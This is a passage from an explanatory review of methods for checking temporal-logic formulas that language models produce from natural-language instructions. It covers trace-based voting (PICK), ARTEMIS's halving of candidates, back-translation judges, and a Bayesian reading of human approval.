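- If the person rejects a trace, each candidate that allows it gets a downvote. Candidates that forbid it get nothing, so a formula can't win just because the person disliked the others.
- "Unsure" changes no scores.

Two downvotes eliminate a candidate. To win, a candidate must be the only one left and have at least one upvote, although Prasad and colleagues required four upvotes in their experiments. If the last candidate has too few upvotes, the program keeps showing traces, both ones that the candidate allows and ones that it forbids. The person can change earlier votes at any time, which can bring back an eliminated candidate.

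Prasad and colleagues list three possible outcomes: one candidate wins, the person eliminates all of them, or the votes contradict one another and the scores stay between the two thresholds. The scoring rule makes the third outcome hard to sustain, because every accept or reject on a distinguishing trace gives at least one remaining candidate a downvote. With four candidates, seven such answers always leave at most one. A person could still get stuck by often answering "unsure".

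### What the logic must support

To find a trace that formula A allows and formula B forbids, a program looks for one that satisfies A ∧ ¬B. The logic must therefore be closed under negation and intersection, so that it can also express "not B" and "both A and not B". The program must also be able to decide whether two formulas are equivalent, check whether a formula allows a given trace, and generate examples quickly. LTL meets these conditions. For the experiment, Prasad and colleagues generated traces with Spot, a toolkit that converts LTL formulas into automata.

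Prasad and colleagues explain that adapting PICK to a new language means replacing the module that tests membership, checks equivalence and generates distinguishing examples. This module is separate from the voting procedure. So far they have released a finished tool only for regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text.

Signal temporal logic (STL) only partly meets the conditions. Over continuous time, no algorithm can decide in general whether two STL formulas are equivalent. Equivalence becomes decidable when time is discrete, the intervals are bounded and the map is a finite grid, as in the capture-the-flag experiment.

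### A vote on the laboratory rule

In this invented run, a person describes the laboratory rule and a language model returns four candidates.

| Candidate | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A | (¬lab U clean) ∧ F lab | Stay out until a cleaning, and visit eventually |
| B | F clean ∧ F lab | A cleaning and a visit, in any order |
| C | ¬lab U clean | Stay out until a cleaning, with no need to visit |
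| D | ¬lab U (clean ∧ lab) | Stay out, then be inside at the very step when a cleaning finishes |

Candidate A is correct. Candidate D is what a reader with the Exclusive U misconception would think the first part of A means. The next table shows each candidate's upvotes and downvotes after every vote, where "1/2" means one upvote and two downvotes.

| Round | Trace | Vote | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
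| 1 | nothing, clean, lab | Accept | 1/0 | 1/0 | 1/0 | 0/1 |
| 1 | lab, clean, lab | Reject | 1/0 | 1/1 | 1/0 | 0/1 |
| 2 | clean, nothing, nothing | Reject | 1/0 | 1/1 | 1/1 | 0/1 |
| 2 | lab, nothing, clean | Reject | 1/0 | 1/2, out | 1/1 | 0/1 |
| 3 | nothing, clean, nothing | Reject | 1/0 | 1/2 | 1/2, out | 0/1 |
| 3 | clean, nothing, lab | Accept | 2/0 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 0/2, out |

Formula A is selected after six votes, though the stricter rule from the experiments would require two more upvotes. Two traces in which the robot enters a dirty laboratory eliminate B, the loose formula that people are likely to approve when they read it. Random examples could easily miss such traces, but searching for traces on which A and B disagree finds them immediately.

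If the model had not produced A, the same six votes would have eliminated B, C and D. The person would then know something was wrong and could reword the description. PICK keeps the old votes and applies them to the new candidates.

The result depends on whether the person is willing to reject traces. If they accept every trace, then after four votes A, C and D each have at least two downvotes, and the loose rule, B, wins with three upvotes and one downvote. Siu and colleagues found signs of this tendency to accept when people judged whole specifications, but it may be weaker for single behaviors. Prasad and colleagues don't report how often their participants accepted bad traces compared with how often they rejected good ones.

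### The LTL experiment

The 50 participants were workers on Prolific, a recruitment site for online studies. They needed some programming experience and familiarity with Boolean logic, but not with temporal logic. In slides for a talk, Prasad and colleagues describe them as having "essentially no knowledge of LTL". A tutorial introduced a panel with red, green and blue lights and explained what it means for a trace to match a sentence. Participants practiced on three or four traces with feedback, then classified traces for three sentences without ever seeing a formula.

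Prasad and colleagues took the candidate formulas from what people trained in LTL had written for the same sentences in two earlier studies of misconceptions, the first by Greenman and colleagues. No language model wrote any of them. The wrong candidates were mistakes that people had made, and the right formula was always on the list.

| Sentence | Candidates | Odds of success compared with the first group of trained people | Compared with the second group | Median votes, everyone | Median votes, those who got it right |
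|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first | 9 | 6.3 times | 6.4 times | 13 | 14 |
| Red is on for zero or more states, then goes off for good | 7 | 1.6 times | 1.2 times | 10 | 16 |
| Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later | 3 | 0.5 times | 0.6 times | 8 | 8 |

Odds are the number of right answers divided by wrong ones. If a quarter of trained people had got the first sentence right, an odds ratio of 6.3 would mean that about two in three novices did. Only the first sentence showed a statistically significant difference. On the third sentence, novices did worse than both trained groups, and the difference from the first group was fairly close to significant (p = 0.07).

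Over all three sentences, the novices were right in 84 of 150 cases (56 percent). The trained people were right in 104 of 240 cases (43 percent) in one earlier study and 59 of 134 (44 percent) in the other. Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the novices were at most ten percentage points worse than the trained people. The test was positive against both groups for the first sentence, positive against one group and inconclusive against the other for the second, and inconclusive against both for the third. The pooled test was clearly positive, but much of that result comes from the first sentence.

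The experiment had no control group of its own and used earlier data for comparison. The people in the earlier data had to write a formula from scratch, which is the hardest of the LTL tasks that Greenman and colleagues tested, while the novices had a list that contained the correct formula. The comparison shows that voting on traces with PICK can give a novice the correct formula about as reliably as a trained person can write it. It doesn't show that PICK works better than giving people the same list without it, or that novices do better with PICK than trained people do with it.

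The third sentence may have gone badly because its right formula, G(red → F blue), is one of the most familiar forms in LTL, so classifying traces could save trained people little trouble. The voting may also have been harder. Both wrong candidates were looser than the right formula, so every acceptable trace satisfied all three, and accepting it eliminated nothing. To eliminate a wrong candidate, participants had to reject at least two bad traces that it allowed. One such trace is "blue, red, none", which both wrong formulas allow but the sentence forbids, because no blue light follows the red one. A participant who saw both colors and didn't check the order would have accepted it.

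### What a wrong vote costs

The right formula allows exactly the acceptable traces, so it gets a downvote whenever a person accepts a bad trace or rejects a good one. A second downvote eliminates it, so PICK can find the right formula only if the person leaves at most one mistake uncorrected.

This is demanding over a whole session. Someone who casts 13 votes, the median for the first sentence, and misjudges each trace independently with 5 percent probability will make at most one mistake 86 percent of the time. With a 10 percent error rate, this falls to 62 percent. The novices' 56 percent success rate is therefore consistent with judging about nine in ten traces correctly.

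The limit of two downvotes is a compromise. In pilot rounds with regular expressions, a single downvote eliminated a candidate, and a large share of participants eliminated every candidate. Users can raise the limit for more protection from slips, but then they have to judge more traces. On the second sentence, participants who got the answer right cast a median of 16 votes, compared with 10 for all participants. Many of those who failed must have finished quickly, as one would expect if early mistakes had eliminated the right formula.

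Scattered mistakes mostly lead to no formula being selected, since the wrong candidates keep getting downvotes too. Consistent mistakes are worse, because someone who misunderstands the description in the same way every time may select a wrong formula and be reassured by its several upvotes.

### Regular expressions and access-control policies

Prasad and colleagues ran two more experiments, this time with control groups, one on regular expressions and one on access-control policies. A regular expression specifies which strings of characters are allowed, such as valid times of day. An access-control policy specifies who may do what to which resource. The examples were strings and access requests instead of traces. Each experiment had three groups of 50 people. The control group saw no examples and chose from a list of candidates, but could also answer that none was right or that they were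 unsure. The second group used PICK with the list visible, and the third used PICK with the list hidden. The table gives the percentage of people who got each problem right.

| Problem | Control | PICK, list visible | PICK, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of *a* and *b* with a *b* in every even position | 22 | 60 | 72 |
| Times in 24-hour format | 62 | 66 | 84 |
| Calendar dates (no right candidate) | 26 | 70 | 66 |
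| Variable names | 50 | 58 | 58 |
| Policy for accounting documents | 40 | 66 | 70 |
| Policy for a gradebook | 46 | 68 | 66 |
| Policy for firewalls and servers | 46 | 60 | 64 |

The PICK groups did better than the control group in all 14 comparisons, and eight of the differences were significant at the 5 percent level. After a strict correction for running 14 tests, only the results for the *a* and *b* words and the dates would remain significant. The effect on the other problems is probably real but less certain, and could be anywhere from a few points to 30 or more.

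On the problem with the *a* and *b* words, 19 of the 50 people in the control group, who only read the patterns, chose one that looks right but matches only words of even length. A single example such as "aba", which meets the description but doesn't match the pattern, exposes the mistake. None of the 13 people in the control group who regularly used regular expressions got both this problem and the one about dates right.

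### When none of the candidates is right

Choosing from a list is dangerous when every candidate is wrong, and the dates problem tests this case. People had to pick a pattern for valid dates in month/day/year form from four incorrect candidates. Of the 50 people in the control group, only 13 (26 percent) said that none was right, while 32 chose one of the wrong patterns, and 19 of those chose the same one. That pattern looks careful because it treats the months separately, but it swaps the month lengths, so it allows April 31 and forbids January 31.

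Most people picked a specification even though they were free to reject them all, which confirms the worry about Siu and colleagues' proposal to show people several specifications. With PICK, 70 percent of the group that saw the list and 66 percent of the group that didn't correctly eliminated every candidate.

Some of that success could be accidental, because a careless participant who eliminates every candidate scores as correct on this problem, and PICK makes that easy to do. On the other three text problems, which had a right candidate, between 16 and 42 percent of PICK users failed, so at most 42 percent can have eliminated every candidate. The success rates of 66 and 70 percent for dates are well above that, so many participants must have been responding to actual faults in the patterns.

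The access-control experiment shows the downside of this tendency. The right policy was always on the list, but PICK users were two to four times as likely as the control group to eliminate every policy. Prasad and colleagues noticed this only afterwards and didn't test its significance. They consider it mostly good news, since a user with no policy knows there is a problem, while users in the control group tended to leave with a wrong policy similar to the right one. PICK seems to replace some false acceptances with false rejections, which is usually preferable for a rule about safety. But an impatient user might respond by going back to a language model and taking its first answer.

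### Hiding the formulas

Prasad and colleagues saw reasons both to show users the candidate formulas and to hide them. An experienced user may find it tedious to judge examples without seeing the formulas. A user with a misconception may misread the formulas and then judge the examples to fit the misreading. In the experiments, showing or hiding the formulas made no significant difference on any of the seven problems.

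With 50 people in each group, a difference of less than about 20 points could easily have gone undetected. The largest gap, on the times problem, was 18 points in favor of hiding the list (p = 0.065). The LTL experiment provides no evidence on the effect of hiding the list because all its participants worked without it.

In the regular-expression experiment, 44 of the 50 people in each PICK group still said that seeing the list of formulas was or would be useful. Six of the ten advanced users who had seen the list said they would have chosen confidently on every problem without testing any examples, compared with two of the 14 who hadn't seen it. That confidence was probably misplaced, given how the regular users in the control group performed.

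The hidden-list results both support and weaken the claim that people can audit logical task models. They show that a person can help find the right formula without understanding the notation, which is what a robot's owner needs. But they also mean that the formula's readability contributed nothing to the result, and that logic mattered because a computer could calculate with it.

### The right formula has to be on the list

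In the LTL experiment the right formula was always available, but in practice a language model has to produce it. In *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models English sentences from textbooks and the Greenman study to translate into formulas, then checked the answers with a model checker. On average, 24 percent were equivalent to the intended formula. The best models exceeded 61 percent when they built the formula out of Python code instead of writing it directly. The newest model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, so current ones very likely do better.

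If four attempts were independent, the list would include the right formula about two times in three at a success rate of 24 percent, and 98 percent of the time at a rate of 61 percent. But attempts by one model aren't independent. A model that misinterprets a sentence once will often do so again, and a model trained on people's formulas may reproduce their misconceptions. Using several models should help, though they may share mistakes too.

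Candidates can also come from the LTL Tutor's method of rewriting a formula according to known misconceptions, which Prasad and colleagues call semantic mutation. Their example is "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination", which they formalize as G(on U (¬on ∧ dest)). Ordinary mutation swaps or moves symbols and can produce G((¬on ∧ dest) U on), which nobody would mean. Semantic mutation produces the alternatives that a user most needs to tell apart: on U (¬on ∧ dest), which reflects the Implicit G misconception, and G(on U dest), which reflects Exclusive U.

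Mutation works best when the original formula is right, because its rewrites turn a right formula into plausible wrong ones. If the language model has left out an "always", the rewrites usually won't put it back. A system could also apply the rewrites in reverse, adding an "always" where one might be missing. Neither version has been tested with people in LTL, because the experiment used formulas that earlier participants had written.

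It is easiest to notice that the correct formula is missing from the candidates when the wrong ones fail in different ways. If they all share a mistake, no distinguishing trace reveals it. Suppose the candidates for the laboratory rule are F lab, F clean and F clean ∧ F lab, all of which let the robot in before the cleaning. The first two drop out once the person has rejected enough traces with no cleaning or no visit, leaving F clean ∧ F lab. This formula remains without any upvotes, because every acceptable trace satisfies all three formulas and so never appears as a distinguishing one.

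The upvote requirement matters at this point because it forces the program to show traces that the remaining candidate allows. If the program draws three-step traces at random, five in seven will look fine. With one upvote required, the wrong rule wins 92 percent of the time, even if the person judges every trace correctly. With four required, it still wins about 55 percent of the time. Prasad and colleagues suggest that users in critical settings could keep judging traces after one candidate is left, and this example strongly supports doing so.

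Better language models will reduce these problems, but systems will still need to ask users what they mean. Prasad and colleagues point out that a request for "dates" doesn't specify whether the day or the month comes first, so even a perfect model couldn't know. Similarly, the instruction to "clean the lab and have the robot visit it" doesn't specify whether the cleaning must come first. A good model might return both the ordered and the unordered rule, and the system could then ask the user whether a trace in which the robot visits before the lab is clean is acceptable.

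### The person has to be able to judge the traces

PICK asks people whether an example behavior is acceptable instead of whether a formula is right, which helps only if behaviors are easier to judge. For the colored lights, they probably were. Large formulas don't necessarily need long traces, and Prasad and colleagues say that traces of two or three states can separate even the longer candidates in their experiment. Other methods shorten the traces or choose each one to halve the remaining candidates, whereas PICK uses a reasonably good trace that it can find within about a second, so that the user doesn't have to wait.

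The approach is harder to apply to database queries. Prasad and colleagues decided against supporting SQL partly because a query's result makes sense only next to the tables it came from. A user who sees a total of 4,317 can't tell whether it is right without redoing the sum. A robot's trace could be similarly hard to judge if it listed 30 positions and 12 sensor readings at each step, although the same trace drawn as a path on a map might take a few seconds to judge.

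A program that generates traces from formulas also has no information about which traces can occur. Roy and Huang's two taxi rules agree on every trace that can occur in practice, but they aren't logically equivalent, so PICK would treat them as rivals and show the user a delivery without a pickup. The user might reject it as nonsense, accept it because the passenger arrived, or answer "unsure" and leave both formulas as candidates. A model of the environment would let the program skip such traces, but someone would then have to check that model too.

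The experiments also made judging easier than it would be for people with their own tasks. Participants compared each trace with a written sentence, and those in the regular-expression study were told to follow the stated description rather than their own intuition. If someone teaching their own robot casts conflicting votes, the cause may be a slip, an unclear wish or a change of mind, but the scores are the same in each case.

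## Reducing what a person must check: small traces and machine-checked paraphrases

PICK asks people to judge whole behaviors, and longer lists of candidates take more judgments. Industrial requirements increase both kinds of work because they can mention half a dozen variables and, once a language model formalizes them, lead to hundreds of candidates. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) presents ARTEMIS, a system that tries to reduce both. It shows traces for one part of a requirement at a time and picks each trace so that either answer removes about half of the remaining candidates. Other researchers have language models check the formula before any person sees it.

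### English with a fixed translation

In ARTEMIS, the language model rewrites the requirement in a restricted form of English, usually FRETish, rather than in LTL. Each sentence in this restricted English has exactly one translation into logic. FRETish belongs to FRET, a NASA tool that Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues describe in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*. For each FRETish sentence, FRET produces a fuller English explanation, a diagram and temporal logic formulas. According to NASA (2022), the tool also includes a framework for verifying the translation.

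Apart from the name of the component and the word "shall", which don't affect the formula, a FRETish sentence can contain four things:

- The scope gives the periods when the rule applies, as in "while the autopilot is on".
- The condition triggers the rule. "Upon" triggers it when the condition first becomes true, and "whenever" triggers it at every step where the condition is true.
- The timing is a phrase such as "immediately", "at next point", "eventually" or "within 5 ticks".
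- The response is what must then happen.

If a plane exceeds a sensor limit for ten steps in a row, "upon limit" triggers the response once and "whenever limit" triggers it ten times. Many English speakers would use the two words interchangeably, so their fixed meanings help only readers who know them.

The laboratory rule has a similar problem in the standard catalog of property patterns. ARTEMIS can also use PSP, a structured English that extends this catalog. In the catalog, "before a cleaning, the robot is never in the laboratory" becomes F clean → (¬lab U clean). If nobody ever cleans the laboratory, this formula allows the robot to enter, but the intended clause, ¬lab U clean, does not. The English sentence sounds right for both formulas, and a reader would have to think of the case with no cleaning to notice the difference.

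### Judging one part at a time

Mendoza and colleagues' main example is a Lockheed Martin requirement that an autopilot pull the plane up when it exceeds sensor limits. The language model splits the requirement into three parts and proposes FRETish candidates for each.

| Part | Words in the requirement | Candidates | Variables in the traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | "when the pilot is not in control", and without failures | while !standby & support & !fail | None needed, since there is one candidate |
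| Condition | "Exceeding sensor limits" | upon limit; whenever limit | The limit, and a placeholder for the response |
| Timing and response | "shall latch an autopilot pullup" | Nine, including immediately, at next point and eventually | The pull-up |

The user first checks that the split keeps everything in the original sentence and that each part fits a field of FRETish. In one failed attempt, the model dropped the clause about the pilot and the failures, so the user would reject the split.

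FRETish defines the meaning of whole sentences only, so showing traces for one part of a requirement takes an extra step. Mendoza and colleagues choose values for the variables in the other parts so that only the part being checked matters. For example, if the full rule is G((¬fail ∧ limit) → X pullup), there is no failure, and the plane exceeds the limit only at the first step, then the full rule holds exactly when X pullup holds. ARTEMIS can therefore use X pullup as a stand-in, which the researchers call a proxy. It accepts a set of proxies only if such values exist for every version of the other parts. This means that if the person rejects a trace that X pullup allows, they would also reject some complete behavior that the full rule allows, whichever scope and condition turn out to be right.

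The argument depends on people judging a fragment as they would judge the whole behavior. A trace for the last part shows only whether the autopilot pulls up at each step, so the person has to remember that the trigger came at step one. They also have to interpret "latch". Mendoza and colleagues point out that the word leaves open when the pull-up starts and how long it lasts. An engineer who takes it to mean "switch on and keep on" would reject a trace where the pull-up lasts one step, but that rejection helps only if one of the nine candidates also requires the pull-up to stay on.

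### Halving the candidates

The earlier system LTLTalk, from Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar's *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (2020), also shows users distinguishing traces. A model checker takes the two candidates that the system's language component ranks highest and finds a trace that one allows and the other forbids. Whether the user accepts or rejects the trace, the answer eliminates at least one candidate, so narrowing n candidates to one may take up to n − 1 answers. A short list therefore needs few questions, and Gavran and colleagues report that their method asks users only a few.

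ARTEMIS compares all the candidates for a part at once. It looks for the trace that splits them most evenly between those that allow it and those that forbid it.

Suppose there are 16 candidates, "pull up within 1 tick" through "pull up within 16 ticks", and the person wants "within 6 ticks". A trace where the first pull-up comes at tick 9 satisfies the eight loosest candidates and violates the other eight.

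| First pull-up in the trace | Answer | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Tick 9 | Reject | 1 to 8 |
| Tick 5 | Accept | 5 to 8 |
| Tick 7 | Reject | 5 and 6 |
| Tick 6 | Accept | 6 |

Four answers are enough here whichever candidate is right, but LTLTalk could need 15. If the person wanted a limit of 16 ticks and LTLTalk ranked tighter limits as more likely, it would compare 1 with 2, then 2 with 3, and so on, and each acceptance would remove only one candidate.

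Halving isn't always possible. If the candidates were "exactly 1 tick after the trigger" through "exactly 16", every trace would fit at most one of them, so a rejection would remove at most one and the worst case would be 15 answers again. Mendoza and colleagues prove that nearly all possible sets of candidates allow something close to halving as the sets grow. But the proof counts every set equally, and a language model's guesses are not a random sample of sets. Their experiments are better evidence, because the number of traces grew roughly like the logarithm of the number of candidates.

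FRET's own simulation lets a user explore how a single formula behaves, which is useful for someone who already suspects a particular fault, but it doesn't compare candidates. Someone checking "upon limit" would have to think of a plane that stays over the limit for several steps, whereas a trace that distinguishes "upon" from "whenever" would show them that case.

Asking fewer questions also gives people fewer chances to make a mistake. Both ARTEMIS and LTLTalk drop a candidate as soon as one answer contradicts it, so a single wrong answer permanently removes the right formula. If a person misjudges each trace independently 5 percent of the time, they have an 81 percent chance of answering four questions without a mistake, but only a 46 percent chance of doing so for 15. PICK uses extra votes to tolerate one mistake, and nobody has tested whether ARTEMIS would do better with the same tolerance.

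### Results with a simulated user

Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on 218 requirements from five datasets. The datasets covered a medical ventilator (121 requirements), robots that work with people in the nuclear industry (46), an indoor positioning system (22), Lockheed Martin aircraft (15), and a mix of driving, robotics and electronics (14).

In the test of translation accuracy, each method produced ten candidates per requirement and succeeded if at least one was equivalent to a formula that experts considered plausible. ARTEMIS succeeded 1.57 times as often as the best rival method with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.43 times as often with GPT-4.1. Its advantage was largest on the ventilator requirements with Gemini and on the positioning system with GPT-4.1, and it almost disappeared on the mixed set. These ratios give little indication of how often ARTEMIS succeeds. On 101 requirements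 that one rival method couldn't split up, ARTEMIS succeeded 61 percent of the time with Gemini and 27 percent with GPT-4.1. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably raise every method's scores.

User effort was measured as the number of traces needed to arrive at a plausible formula. ARTEMIS needed 1.74 times fewer traces than LTLTalk on average, and 2.52 times fewer for requirements with more than ten candidate formulas. The highest count for any requirement was 11 with ARTEMIS and 93 with LTLTalk. The average gain is modest because many requirements had few candidates, and with three candidates both methods need at most two answers.

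A program, not a person, accepted or rejected each of these traces according to a formula that an expert had judged plausible, so the answers were always right and consistent. The result shows that ARTEMIS asks fewer questions, but not how long people take to answer them or how often they answer correctly. Mendoza and colleagues assume that checking the split takes negligible effort.

ARTEMIS's traces were only slightly smaller than LTLTalk's. ARTEMIS showed an average of 3.33 variables per trace, and LTLTalk showed about 1.4 times as many. ARTEMIS's traces were a little longer, though, at 3.1 steps against 2.6. Multiplying the averages gives roughly ten true-or-false values per trace for ARTEMIS and twelve for LTLTalk. If the small traces make judging easier, it is probably because each one concerns a single phrase of the requirement. ARTEMIS was also slower, taking 19 seconds on average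 to generate traces and about 40 minutes in the worst case.

The simulation also hides a more serious problem. For 31 of the 218 requirements, the language model produced no plausible formula even after 1,000 attempts. In the comparison of effort, the researchers added the experts' formulas to the list, so it always contained a correct one. In practice, the lists for those 31 requirements wouldn't, and ARTEMIS can't detect this from the person's answers. At least one candidate accepts each distinguishing trace and at least one rejects it, so at least one survives whatever the person says. PICK can eliminate every candidate, and it also tests the last one with further traces. Without a similar step, a careful engineer could answer every question correctly and still end up with a wrong formula. Testing the surviving formula on a few complete behaviors would be an easy safeguard.

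### Translating the formula back into English

Back-translation aims to catch incorrect formulas without using traces. One language model translates the formula into English, and another compares the translation with the original instruction. In *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 wrote the back-translations and GPT-5.4 scored them from 0 to 100 on logical structure, temporal operators, time constraints and overall meaning. The researchers averaged the scores.

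One instruction in their data said that if prop_1 holds, then prop_2, and that "this scenario has to always hold for the first 3 to 12 time units". The translator wrote G[3,12](prop_1 → prop_2), which applies the if-then rule only between times 3 and 12. The reference formula was G(prop_1 → G[3,12] prop_2), which requires prop_2 to hold from 3 to 12 time units after each time prop_1 holds. The back-translation rendered the translator's formula faithfully, the judge scored time constraints at only 40, and the system withheld the formula. This is a success for the method, although a person could reasonably read the instruction the way the translator did.

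Wang and colleagues combined back-translation with a consistency check. They asked the translator for five formulas and counted how many fell outside the largest group of equivalent ones. The table shows how well each signal separated wrong formulas from right ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every wrong formula looked more suspicious than every right one. SpaTiaL is a logic for the positions of objects over time.

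| Logic | Translator's error rate, by difficulty | Back-translation | Consistency | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL | 42 to 55% | 0.634 | 0.655 | 0.706 |
| LTL | 50 to 65% | 0.693 | 0.606 | 0.712 |
| SpaTiaL | 4 to 31% | 0.871 | 0.867 | 0.920 |

Wang and colleagues used a different translator for SpaTiaL, a small, specially trained model, so the better scores don't show that SpaTiaL is easier to check. For STL, the step through English made almost no difference. A judge that compared the formula directly with the instruction scored 0.630. Averaging three kinds of judge raised the score only to 0.656, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the judges making the same mistakes.

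They then set a threshold so that, on average, the system would accept a wrong formula for at most 10 percent of all instructions. It accepted 35 percent of the STL translations and withheld the rest. By their formulas, it could have accepted about 21 percent within the same limit by choosing at random, and about 63 percent with a score that perfectly separated correct translations from wrong ones. The signals are therefore useful but far from perfect. Because the limit counts every instruction, including those where the system withheld the formula, up to 29 percent of the accepted formulas could be wrong. For LTL, the translator made so many errors that the system couldn't meet the limit and withheld everything.

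The guarantee also requires new instructions to resemble those the researchers used to set the threshold. When they set it on one level of difficulty and tested it on another, the share of accepted errors rose to between 11 and 15 percent. A filter for unusual instructions brought four of the six cases back under the limit.

### Model judges and experts

Wang and colleagues measured correctness against reference formulas and didn't compare the judge with people. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for a related task, translation into ATL, a logic that adds statements about what a group of agents can bring about. Two experts labeled translations as right or wrong and agreed on 99.5 percent of them. The researchers then compared six model judges with the experts on 598 translations.

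The best judge, Llama-3.3-70B, agreed with the experts 82 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for GPT-5.4 and 51 percent for GPT-5.2. After correcting for chance agreement, the figures are 0.59, 0.24 and 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Aruta and colleagues deliberately included many translations that the judges disagreed about, so agreement on ordinary translations would probably be higher.

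The weaker judges were mostly too strict. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 often rejected a formula because it named a proposition "patient_discharged" where the reference used "discharged". The experts agreed with Llama in 160 of the 186 audited cases where both models rejected a translation that Llama accepted.

Wang and colleagues relied on the same two models, but the results don't carry over directly. Their STL and LTL instructions used fixed labels such as prop_1, which removes the problem with names. Aruta and colleagues' judges also compared a formula with a reference formula, while a judge of back-translations compares only two English sentences, without being given the right answer. That task could well be harder.

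### Shared misreadings and faulty instructions

Back-translation can fail even if every model involved is competent. Suppose a person wants the lab cleaned before the robot visits it, but says only "clean the lab and have the robot visit it". The formula F clean ∧ F lab, which doesn't specify an order, translates back into nearly the same words. It therefore passes the judge's check, which can't detect a requirement missing from the person's words.

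The benchmark that Wang and colleagues used gives conflicting reference formulas for 114 instructions. For these, the same formula counts as right in one place and wrong in another, so no judge that sees only the instruction and the formula can always agree with the benchmark.

Two models can also share a misreading. If the translator omits "always" and returns ¬stairs ∧ F door, and the back-translator makes the Implicit G mistake, it will write "the robot stays off the stairs and eventually reaches the door", which hides the error. For STL and LTL, Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 both to write the formulas and to translate them back, which makes a shared mistake more likely. Their consistency check has the same weakness. When the translator's five STL formulas agreed, 37.5 percent were still wrong, and back-translation separated those errors from correct formulas only slightly better than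 chance (0.600).

Part of this is avoidable. A program can translate a formula into English by fixed rules, much as FRET explains its own sentences, without ever adding an "always" that isn't there. The language model would then only have to compare two English sentences. None of the variants that Wang and colleagues tested does this. A language model is also a poor substitute for a model checker in deciding whether a trace satisfies a formula. In the best setup that Danso and colleagues tried, models wrongly accepted 19 percent of traces that broke the formula and wrongly rejected 22 percent of traces that satisfied it, mostly where temporal operators were nested. Some of those models are several years old, but a model checker answers this question exactly.

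Defenders of automatic checks can argue that the checks need not be conclusive, because a person still looks at whatever passes. Fields such as avionics require human validation anyway, so the checks only need to spare people some obvious errors. The consistency results support this argument. When the translator's STL formulas disagreed with one another, 78 percent were wrong, so it makes sense to ask the person to reword the instruction before showing them anything.

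The reply is weaker for filtering a list of candidates. If each answer already halves the list, a filter that removes 8 of 16 candidates saves the person only one answer. With LTLTalk it could save eight. But the filter might remove the right formula, and judges as strict as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 were in Aruta and colleagues' test would do so often. With ARTEMIS, nobody would notice the loss, since one of the wrong candidates always survives. It would be safer to use the model's scores to decide which instructions a person should check first, and to leave every well-formed candidate on the list.

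## How much a person's approval tells you

Every method so far ends with a person approving a formula or a set of example behaviors. How much that approval should raise trust in the formula depends on what the person was asked and how often they would have approved a wrong formula.

The table compares the main experiments in which people gave the answers. It leaves out the tests by Mendoza and colleagues and by Roy and Huang, which used simulated users.

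| Experiment | What people saw | Who judged | Their question | Who set the standard | Score | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL traces, 2021 | A formula and one trace | 57 logic students | Does the trace satisfy the formula? | The definition of LTL | About 88% | 50% |
| Capture the flag, 2023 | One STL rule and a map | 62 adults, 13 familiar with formal methods | Does every plan that obeys the rule win? (three answers) | The experimenters | 45% | 33% |
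| Reaching a square, 2024 | One STL rule and a map | 43 adults | The same, with two answers | The experimenters | 65% | 50% |
| Regular expressions, list only | Four patterns | 50 programmers | Which pattern is right, if any? | A written description | 22 to 62% | 20% |
| Regular expressions, PICK | Example strings, with or without the patterns | 100 programmers | Is this string acceptable? | A written description | 58 to 84% | Unknown |
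| LTL, PICK | Example traces | 50 people new to LTL | Is this trace acceptable? | A written sentence | 56% | 20% |
| Objects in a box | An arrangement made from the inferred rules | 35 people | Does it match your demonstrations? | The participants, after copying examples | Most agreed | No right answer |

For PICK on LTL, choosing one of the candidates at random would score 20 percent on average. Voting on the traces at random would probably score lower, because it would often eliminate every candidate.

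### What each kind of approval covers

The 88 percent for traces and the 45 percent for capture the flag measure different skills, because the first involves judging a single trace and the second involves judging every plan a rule allows. None of these experiments tested the same people on both skills, but the plans people drew in 2024 suggest that being good at the first doesn't guarantee being good at the second.

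Someone who picks a formula from a list has judged only that it looks better than the others. If they can't answer "none is right", they have to approve a wrong formula whenever the list doesn't contain the right one. Allowing that answer helps less than one might hope, as Prasad and colleagues found with the dates problem in their regular-expression study.

People judging their own task can misread a formula, as the participants in the experiments did, and can also compare it with an incomplete idea of what they want. In the box study by Cuellar and colleagues, nearly every written description left out the rule about keeping objects inside the box. A specification that also left it out would have matched those descriptions on this point, however carefully people read it.

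### Bayes' rule for approvals

Let p be the chance that a formula is right before anyone looks at it. Let a be the share of right formulas that people approve, and f the share of wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an approved formula is right:

P(right | approved) = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·f)

The acceptance rates in the next table are illustrative. No experiment measured them.

| Right formulas approved | Wrong formulas approved | A 50% chance becomes | A 20% chance becomes |
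|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 57% | 25% |
| 80% | 10% | 89% | 67% |

If 20 of 100 formulas are right, the person in the first row approves 16 right ones and 48 wrong ones, so 25 percent of the 64 approved formulas are right. In the second row, the person approves the same 16 right ones but only 8 wrong ones, so about 67 percent of the 24 approved formulas are right.

Both starting points are realistic for formulas that a language model writes, given the error rates that Wang and colleagues found for STL and Danso and colleagues found for LTL. Newer models probably write correct formulas more often, so a person's approval doesn't need to raise confidence as much.

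A person's approval multiplies the odds that a formula is right by a/f, where a is the share of right formulas people approve and f is the share of wrong formulas they approve. If a is 80 percent and f is 60 percent, the ratio is 1.33, so odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 3. If f is 10 percent instead, the ratio is 8, and the same odds become 2 to 1. If people approve right and wrong formulas equally often, the ratio is 1 and their approval provides no evidence that a formula is right.

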